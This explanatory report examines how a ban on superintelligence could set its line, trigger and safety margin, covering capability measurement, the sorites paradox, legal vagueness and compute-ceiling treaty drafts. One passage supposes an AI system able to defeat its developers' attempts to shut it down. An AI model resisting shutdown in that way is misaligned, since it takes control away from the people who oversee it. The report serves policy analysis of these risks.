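# Safety Margins Below a Ban on Superintelligence

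## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade, and since 2025 a loose coalition of scientists, politicians and campaigners has asked governments to forbid it. This is hard to turn into a rule because AI systems improve gradually, through bigger training runs, better methods and better tools, and a law has to set a limit at some point along the way.

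### The Statement on Superintelligence

The coalition's best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can do the work safely and keep the result under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". In a short note above the sentence, the organisers say they are worried about AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and list the harms they fear from it, which range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction.

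Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent living AI researchers, signed the call for a ban. Prince Harry also signed, and news coverage such as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) put him in the headline. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; dated March 2026 on its website), also lists five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a co-founder of Apple, and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. The institute has counted more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

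In Hardin's announcement, Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. That reading fits the text, since the prohibition would end once the two conditions were met. The institute released a poll alongside the statement in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The poll is some evidence of public opinion, though it comes from an organisation campaigning on the question. It remains unclear how anyone would tell that the conditions had been met, because the statement gives no figure for "strong" buy-in and no procedure for establishing a consensus.

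Both conditions concern how the prohibition would end. The text does not settle where it would begin. It includes no test or numerical threshold, and it gives no body the job of deciding whether a given system is too capable. The definition also varies. Hardin's announcement refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the statement's note uses "essentially all". A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and many other tasks, but remained poor at, say, deciding which research project is worth doing, might count as superintelligent under the looser wording but would not under the stricter one. This report uses the stricter definition.

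Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have since proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI, as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September 2026. Researchers have also drafted an international treaty with the same aim.

### How AI systems gain ability

The way AI systems gain new abilities helps explain why it is hard to decide where a ban should start. A modern AI system is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In pre-training, developers have the network predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after every guess the training program adjusts the values slightly to make the right answer more likely. The standard measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetical operations it uses, each of which is called a FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP performs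 a hundred million billion billion operations.

Raw totals of training compute are misleading when methods improve, so effective compute adjusts training compute for the efficiency of the method. If a new technique reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP with that technique has the same effective compute as a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one.

After pre-training, developers train the network further in a stage called post-training. They use examples of good answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can do the marking, as in mathematics and programming. The effect has been large. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than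 our annual report can track*, reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October 2025, and that such gains came largely without bigger training runs. More than a year later, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* still puts reasoning models, which are products of this kind of training, at the core of the last two years' improvements.

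A finished model can also gain ability in two ways that leave its network unchanged. Developers can give it tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code, or a store of notes that it can consult later. Anyone running it can also spend more computing on each question, so that it reasons for longer before it answers. For example, Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, leads the field at its maximum setting on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many test scores. At a lower setting, the same model ties with its rivals at 62, according to the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Each step that adds ability, whether a training run, a model update, a better tool or a longer memory, is an increment.

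### How testers measure ability

The usual way to test an AI system is with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a method for scoring the answers. Almost as soon as a benchmark appears, systems learn to score near the top, and scores on the harder one that replaces it can't be compared with the old scores. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog post from May 2025, explains this cycle clearly.

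METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale for comparing tasks. Its staff measure how long skilled people take to do each task in a large collection, have the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. A higher rate gives a shorter horizon, but Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that the horizon's growth also looks exponential at 80%.

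*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the length of task AI models could manage rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the method needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it passes, and METR (2026) had acknowledged that January that few tasks in its collection were still too hard for the newest models. Results also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test gets out of a model and what someone more persistent could get out of it.

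### Line, trigger and margin

Given a way to measure capability, a ban could be defined by a line, a trigger and a margin. The line is the level of capability that the ban forbids anyone to reach. The trigger is a lower measured level at which a prohibition or duty starts to apply. The margin is the distance between the trigger and the line. If legislators put the line at a time horizon of 1,000 hours and the trigger at 100 hours, the margin is a factor of ten.

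Those figures are invented, and the example makes time horizons look like a better measure than they are, for two reasons. First, METR built its scale on software and research tasks, whereas superintelligence concerns nearly all cognitive work, so a 1,000-hour horizon is at best a proxy for the line. Second, a tenfold increase in horizon does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. Outside that range the straight line fits fairly well, but a margin of "ten times"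 would depend on whether it holds all the way from 100 hours to 1,000, which is a separate question.

### Where the strongest systems stand in December 2026

The frontier moved several times in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released three more Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Fable 5.2 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI claims that Astra leads on a separate test of professional work, but Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* still called Astra the latest frontier model.

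These are only the public ones. METR staff spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data this year and found three unreleased models better than anything the public had seen, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

On 20 November METR also updated its time-horizon chart in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press accounts that recent models, including GPT-6.2's predecessor GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A system with a 40-hour time horizon would need only a 2.5-fold increase to reach the 100-hour trigger in the invented example above.

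The same update also includes weaker results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, got a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the institute's index of capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

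Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous charts are wrong about practical ability, because tests that a machine can mark select for clear-cut problems and leave out the mess of real work. The best evidence for this comes from inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents, working alone on the company's own research tasks, succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, against METR's estimate of a work week. The two measurements differ in tasks and method, so the ratio between them is not very informative. But anyone choosing a trigger for the ban would have to decide which kind of number to use, and the choice could greatly change the date at which the ban takes effect.

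On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical arguments. No person could read that much, but Lean's core program, the kernel, tests each logical step against basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. A day later the two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct in a joint announcement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent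 Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes.

The correctness of the proof is about as secure as machines can make it. But the Fields medalist James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the argument, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The article adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expected human understanding to be hard to reach. The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general one.

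Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right approach and that an internal version of Claude then "far outpaced" him. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The result is mixed evidence about whether AI has crossed the line. Proving a theorem is the clearest example of a task that a machine can mark, and a system can succeed at it while failing to design a useful evaluation. No public system is superintelligent on the strict definition, but the strongest systems have surpassed the best living people on some tasks.

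Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, comparing the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the stock is not immediately deadly, but he worries that the same process may continue to that level. The comparison is open to doubt, since uranium has a single scale of enrichment and AI has no equivalent, but it still illustrates a choice for anyone drafting a ban, which is whether to start it at the threshold of superintelligence or below it.

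## Why no single training run crosses the line

Wherever a ban starts, a developer can argue that its next model should be allowed because it is barely better than one the ban already allows. If that argument justifies the next model, it equally justifies the one after it. This is a case of the sorites paradox, and how philosophers and lawyers have answered the paradox affects how a ban should work and whether it needs a margin.

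### From heaps to AI models

One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't either, because a single grain seems too little to make the difference. Repeating this step for three grains, four grains and so on leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap".

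An argument of this kind needs a series of cases in order, neighbours so alike that it seems arbitrary to treat them differently, and a word that plainly applies at one end of the series but not at the other. A ban on superintelligence seems to supply all of these:

1. The ban allows a model with a time horizon of 40 hours, roughly the level of the strongest public systems.
2. If the ban allows a model, it also allows a model that is 1% better.
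3. So the ban allows a model with a horizon of 40.4 hours, and then (by step 2 again) 40.8 hours, and so on.
4. So the ban allows superintelligence.

The argument takes 324 steps to reach the previous section's invented line, a horizon of 1,000 hours. If horizons kept doubling at their recent pace, developers would cover that distance in about 17 months, or one step every day and a half.

Step 2 is hard to deny because testers cannot detect a difference of 1% when the confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of more than ten. A regulator who allowed one model and banned another that was 1% better could not name any ability that set the two apart.

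The series is less tidy for AI than for wheat. A model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at planning, so ranking models on a single scale requires choosing what to count. Real releases also differ by far more than 1%, and a run that began far below the line and ended far above it would have crossed it in any ordinary sense. But a run consists of a huge number of tiny adjustments to the network, and developers can save a copy at any point. The paradox then applies to the copies, since nobody could identify the adjustment that took the model over the line. A developer could also try to stay within the letter of a ban by dividing a large gain into as many small updates as it liked.

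The argument can also go in the other direction. If the ban forbids a superintelligent model, it forbids a model that is 1% worse, and so on down to a pocket calculator. An opponent of any ban could use this version to argue that the idea of a line is incoherent. The two versions contradict each other, so they can't both be sound, and most philosophers think the form of argument they share is faulty.

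Regulators would face the paradox as a series of decisions, a version philosophers call the forced march. Someone classifies each case in turn and must change their answer at some point or reach an absurd conclusion. The philosopher Diana Raffman has suggested that people who switch also change their minds about the last few cases before the switch. A regulator who finally refused model 200 might then decide that it should have refused models 195 to 199 as well, but their developers might already have released them.

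### What the philosophers' answers mean for a ban

Most proposed solutions reject step 2 for at least one pair of neighbours. They differ on why the step looks true and what happens in the middle of the series.

According to the epistemic theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, because the boundaries depend on how people use the words in ways too complicated to work out. One particular grain turns a pile of wheat into a heap, and one particular 1% improvement makes a model superintelligent. Even the theory's defenders grant that this is hard to believe, but it keeps ordinary logic intact, because every model either is superintelligent or is not. If the theory is right, a ban has a definite line from the day it takes effect, and a company could break the law with no way to know.

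Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. "This model is below the line" might be wholly true of today's systems, half true of a model midway through the series and wholly false of the last one. Suppose its truth falls evenly over the 324 steps. By a standard method of calculation, each claim of the form "if this model is below the line, so is the next" is then about 99.7% true. That explains why the claims are so convincing, but the small shortfalls add up, so the conclusion is false. A ban built on this idea could tighten gradually as models approached the line, but it would still need a number at which the prohibition began, because a developer either starts a training run or doesn't. Critics also ask what determines the degrees.

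Supervaluationists hold that there is no fact of the matter about borderline cases of a vague word, because nobody has decided precisely what the word means. They consider every reasonable way of making the word precise, and count a sentence as true only if it is true on all of them. "Some step in the series makes a model superintelligent" is true, because every precise definition puts the crossing somewhere, but "Step 200 makes a model superintelligent" is not, because reasonable definitions disagree about where. Many logicians dislike this result, but it describes the position of someone drafting a ban fairly well. Lawmakers could choose any of the reasonable definitions without making a mistake, but until they chose one, a court would have no standard to apply to models in the middle of the series.

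Raffman's later theory reaches a similar conclusion without the unusual logic. She argues that a vague word has several permissible stopping places, any of which competent speakers may use. For ballerinas, "old" can stop applying at 33, 32 or 31.5. Two governments that defined superintelligence slightly differently could therefore both be using the word correctly. A treaty between them would need a single number so that they could coordinate, even if neither government's number was the only correct one.

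The point where borderline cases begin is as blurred as the line itself, a difficulty philosophers call higher-order vagueness, so a drafter cannot avoid the problem by starting the ban there. Lawmakers can avoid it only by stipulating the trigger as a number on some test.

### What a regulator can know near the boundary

Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of hidden boundaries, has an argument that bears more directly on margins. He argues that someone with imprecise information can know that a shade is blue only if very slightly different shades are also blue. Otherwise, they are right by luck. Under his more general margin-for-error principle, if two cases differ only slightly and someone knows that a description fits one, it also fits the other.

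Model 0 in the series has the 40-hour horizon, and model 323, at about 995 hours, is the last one below the line. If testers knew that model 323 was below the line, then by the principle model 324 would be below it too. Model 324 is not below the line, so testers cannot know that model 323 is, however confident they are. The most capable model they can know to be below the line is model 322 at best.

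That is the smallest possible gap, and real tests are much coarser. If testers cannot reliably distinguish horizons that differ by a factor of two, which is about 70 steps, they can know that a system is below the line only up to a horizon of about 500 hours. If the same limit applies to their judgement of what they know, a regulator that must be sure it knows has to stop at about 250 hours. The factor of two is only an assumption. The principle doesn't determine the size of the gap, which depends on how good the tests are.

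This argument shows that testers can't always know which side of the line a model is on, but not that a ban needs a margin. By the same reasoning, testers can't know that a model is above the line until its horizon reaches about 2,000 hours. A government that allows only models it knows to be below the line will set its trigger at 500 hours, and a government that forbids only models it knows to be above the line will set it at 2,000. Choosing between them requires a view about which mistake is worse. If wrongly allowing a model could be catastrophic and wrongly forbidding one would only waste money and time, the lower trigger is better, but that conclusion rests on a judgement about harm and does not follow from the logic of vague words.

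Criminal law often leans the other way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, Timothy Endicott gives the example of a rule that courts should apply vague criminal statutes only in clear cases. Under such a rule, a statute that simply made "superintelligence" a crime would begin to apply somewhere above the line, so legislators who wanted a margin would have to write one into the statute.

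Williamson's explanation is also disputed. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that it fails where the quantity could not easily have been different. A finished model might be such a case, since its ability is settled before testing starts. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, accept for most of their paper that vague words have sharp boundaries, but reject Williamson's account of why nobody can find them. These objections weaken the claim that a margin for error governs all imprecise knowledge, but they do little to help a regulator whose tests are noisy.

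### A vague line and an unknown line

The phrase "not knowing where the line is" conflates two problems, and the first is that the definition is vague. Even a perfect record of how a model did on every cognitive task would not settle whether beating everyone at 96% of them counts as "essentially all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness makes the same point about obesity, where past a certain stage doubt about whether someone is obese comes from the concept and not from a lack of tests. In 1902 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined this sort of uncertainty as not arising from "any ignorance of the interpreter".

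The other problem is that nobody knows at what level of ability, if any, a system could defeat its developers' attempts to shut it down. That level could be fairly sharp, but better wording would not reveal it.

Lawmakers can fix vagueness by choosing a precise definition. They could define superintelligence as outperforming the best human on 95% of a published list of tasks, and most models would then clearly fall on one side or the other. But lawmakers still wouldn't know whether 95% is far below the dangerous level or already past it. Research can help answer that question, but no experiment can settle what "essentially all" means.

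A safety margin makes sense because we don't know exactly where the danger begins or how capable a particular model is. If the only problem were that "superintelligence" is a vague term, a ban would hardly need a margin, since any threshold in the borderline region would do as well as any other. Williamson thinks vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance, but the distinction matters even on his theory, because nobody is harmed merely because a model has started to satisfy a definition.

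### Steps that are each worth taking

People can also go too far when they know exactly what lies ahead. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the device has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week the man can try all of them, and must then return to his current setting and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently go back down.

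He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each move up seems to bring him money without adding pain. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain, and he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a loop, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst.

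AI development has some of the same features. Each new model brings revenue and useful work, it is hardly more dangerous than the last, and a developer can't take back a model that outsiders have already copied. But the self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, whereas an AI company collects the revenue and shares the danger with everyone else. He can also sample setting 1,000 before he commits, and nobody can sample superintelligence. His problem is purely one of vagueness, and complete information doesn't solve it.

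Quinn's answer is that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But if he plans to stop at setting 200, he will still prefer 201 when he gets there, and under the standard theory of rational choice he should not give up something that he prefers, all things considered. One approach that White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* depends on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention, and this seems to be the right approach to pursue. At setting 200 the man learns nothing that he didn't know when he made his plan, so he has no new reason to abandon it. AI developers are in a harder position because they learn a great deal between one model and the next. Some of what they learn might justify moving the stopping point, but some of it will only seem to.

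Defenders of the standard theory think the self-torturer makes his mistake earlier. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), deny that neighbouring settings are the same to him. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The difference is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, so he should weigh the extra pain against the money, and at some point it will outweigh another $10,000. Regulators could use the same method on AI by tracking how often successive models misbehave over thousands of trials, rather than asking whether any one model seems worse than its predecessor.

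Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the man may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe it on other occasions. They add that the solution fails when each step carries its own small, independent chance of disaster, since every choice is then identical to the last. Their own solution starts from the observation that many projects have no definite moment of completion. Someone who wants a comfortable life has to do enough to achieve it, which means stopping somewhere, even though he doesn't have to stop at any particular step.

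A common complaint against bans is that any stopping point would be arbitrary, but a somewhat arbitrary stopping point can still be justified. The self-torturer can't justify stopping at setting 200 rather than 201, yet he can easily justify stopping at 200 rather than never. He can also try the high settings first, which lets him choose his stopping point with some confidence. A government that can't test the higher levels first has a reason to stop earlier than he would.

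### How the law handles gradual change

A court has to reach a verdict even in a borderline case that a philosopher could leave undecided. Williamson (2016) gives the example of a council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place, where a large fine might depend on the meaning of "heap". Lawmakers mostly avoid such words. Endicott points out that they usually set a minimum tread depth for tyres, or leave the matter to a general rule against careless driving, rather than forbid driving on "bald" tyres.

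A numerical cut-off ends the sorites argument by replacing a vague question with one about a number. Nobody matures overnight on their eighteenth birthday, and a driver just over the blood-alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it. But a person one day short of the age of majority can't vote by arguing that a day makes no difference, because the legal test is based only on date of birth. A cut-off sometimes gives the wrong result, and one for AI would catch some harmless systems.

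A vague standard lets courts respond to conduct too varied for any single measure. In his doctoral thesis, *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) argued that nobody can remove vagueness from law altogether and, more tentatively, that the cases it leaves open are not trivial. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he accepts the consequence that judges can't always decide a case by applying the law.

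Endicott illustrates this in the encyclopedia with an English case from 1951, *Garner v Burr*. The law required vehicles on public roads to have pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. In his analysis, the law may not have required either answer, since one court gave more weight to certainty in criminal law and the other to Parliament's purpose.

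A court could face the same choice over a system that outperformed everyone at science and programming but was poor at running a business. It might well convict if it looked to the purpose of the ban, and it might acquit if it insisted on certainty. The bigger problem is timing. The judges decided what the word meant after Burr's coop had been down the road, but the damage was small. A developer who trained a system and then waited for a court to decide whether it was superintelligent might have done harm that no verdict could undo. Vague standards suit cases where it is safe to decide afterwards what they cover, so a ban on superintelligence needs a number more than a rule about careless driving does.

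Lawyers also know the sorites argument as a kind of slippery slope. *Living on a Slippery Slope* distinguishes logical slopes, in which consistency seems to force each step, from causal ones, in which one step makes people more likely to take the next. Drawing a line is the usual answer to a logical slope, but it does not answer a causal one because people can move the line.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1985 that every slippery-slope argument depends on a prediction that allowing the harmless case will make the dangerous case more likely. The blog The Incidental Economist gives the example of income tax. A government with the power to tax could in theory take 100% of everyone's income, but no government has a reason to, so the power does not create a slippery slope. Schauer thought people often exaggerate such arguments. The slippery-slope argument about AI is stronger than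 most because several companies have announced that superintelligence is their goal.

A cut-off would not remove that pressure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a post drawn from a 2003 law-review article, describes how courts can extend a precedent through a series of small changes. Legislators could change a trigger the same way. If the limit were a horizon of 100 hours, a company could ask for 101, and the argument for agreeing would be step 2 of the paradox.

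## A low ceiling on training compute

Testers can check a limit on a model's abilities only after the model exists. A limit on training compute is easier to police, because a developer has to plan a training run, pay for it and find the chips in advance. Several writers have therefore proposed that governments ban training runs above a limit so low that no official has to judge how close a model is to superintelligence.

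The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues with a commentary on each article. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

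The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and officials can halt it if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

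Post-training has its own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which also covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement. The ceiling is there because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can stop people from improving them with large amounts of compute. The ceiling applies to each run separately, so a chain of small runs could get around it.

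The draft also controls chips. It measures computing capacity in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored site. The draft sets the limit at 16 to fit its training thresholds. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numbers. A note there says that 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe.

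Existing models could keep running, so the public would not lose the chatbots it has. It would lose better general-purpose ones, potentially for decades.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is not the usual definition, and nobody could safely test whether an AI meets it. The draft therefore has the parties presume that any developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It would not help the developer to argue that its model is harmless or barely better than a legal one.

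### Why the ceiling is so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They limit training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. Someone could steal or leak a dangerous model, and if merely running it could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control every computer able to run it as well as those able to train it.

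They also don't know where the point of no return is, so the first article of the draft forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) as well as building it. They chose a low training compute threshold because they judge that setting it too high would be by far the worse mistake. The threshold, 10^24 FLOP, is below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, and they say the gap also gives "a buffer against algorithmic progress".

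This argument assumes that there is a real chance some larger training run would be catastrophic, that no one can reliably tell which run, and that the result could not be undone. It doesn't assume that superintelligence is close. The authors think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, and they cite surveys in which many experts put the risk at around that level. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute one of those premises or give more weight to the lost benefits than the authors do.

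But it supports a low ceiling in general better than it supports 10^24 in particular. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People have been able to download all three for more than a year, and none has caused a catastrophe, which suggests that runs of that size were safe with the methods of 2025. The main reason to set the ceiling lower is that a run of the same size will produce a stronger model as methods improve.

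### Limits below what already exists

Governments have agreed before to limits that they already exceeded, as a compute ceiling below existing models would require. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers accepted limits on warship displacement that obliged them to scrap dozens of their largest vessels, which the treaty listed by name. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, so each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

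Scher and colleagues also cite the 1974 cap on the size of underground nuclear tests, but the naval and warhead limits are closer parallels because in both cases the parties cut below their existing levels. They claim only that these precedents show a mechanism to be politically and practically possible, not that it would work for AI.

A limit on training compute differs from arms limits in two important ways. First, rivals can watch a navy scrap a ship, but nobody can scrap a model that thousands of people have copied. Second, warheads are themselves the danger, whereas training compute only indicates it. Warship displacement is a better comparison because designers could fit better engines and guns into the same tonnage. But they could not make a ship of 1922 a hundred times more effective in a few years, and AI developers may be able to do something like that with a fixed amount of compute.

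### Two other compute caps

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling as MIRI's later draft, and regulation from 10^21. His treaty is stricter than MIRI's about existing systems, because it bans possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as developing them. It also bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use, and defines superintelligence loosely, as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all" domains.

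Miotti calls his thresholds imperfect proxies and expects governments to lower them as methods improve, so he proposes that the parties meet at least once a year to review them. By that reasoning, if methods became three times as efficient each year, two years of progress would have justified lowering the ceiling from 10^24 FLOP to about 10^23 by 2025, but MIRI's draft also sets it at 10^24.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) sets the ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would require developers to report training totals of 10^25 FLOP or more. No existing model exceeded his ceiling when he wrote in March 2025, so no company would have had to give one up. Unlike MIRI's draft, his proposal also limits how fast a system may run, since even a model trained within the ceiling could be dangerous if it ran fast enough. The limit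 is 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s running one system.

His reason for stopping early resembles MIRI's. Once a company has spent a fortune on a system, it faces enormous pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal the system, so he thinks it is dangerous to build first and assess afterwards. But he accepts that a compute limit won't prevent AI of roughly human level "unless it is quite low". He intends his ceiling to prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence, and for systems short of that he relies on licensing and on making developers strictly liable for harm.

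Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP leaves a safety margin only if danger starts well above it. If a 10^26 FLOP run were already dangerous, that ceiling would be too high from the start, while MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would be a hundred times below the danger threshold. The lower ceiling is safer while the threshold is unknown, but it would prohibit much more safe training if the threshold turned out to be 10^29 FLOP.

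### How fast better methods use up the margin

Suppose the drafters want to stop a 10^24 run from ever matching what a 10^26 run achieves today, where 10^26 is only an assumption. The margin is then a factor of 100 in effective compute. If methods become *r* times as efficient every year, the margin lasts ln 100 / ln *r* years.

Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, from a 2024 study of pre-training led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. At that rate the margin lasts 4.2 years.

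Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The best models had improved by more than their extra compute could explain, and the researchers attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, which closes the gap in 2.6 years. The estimate rises to about ninefold if they follow only the models with the most efficient methods at each date.

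The uncertainty is very large because the estimated value of extra compute is based on only twelve models. The three Llama families imply yearly gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the family with the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

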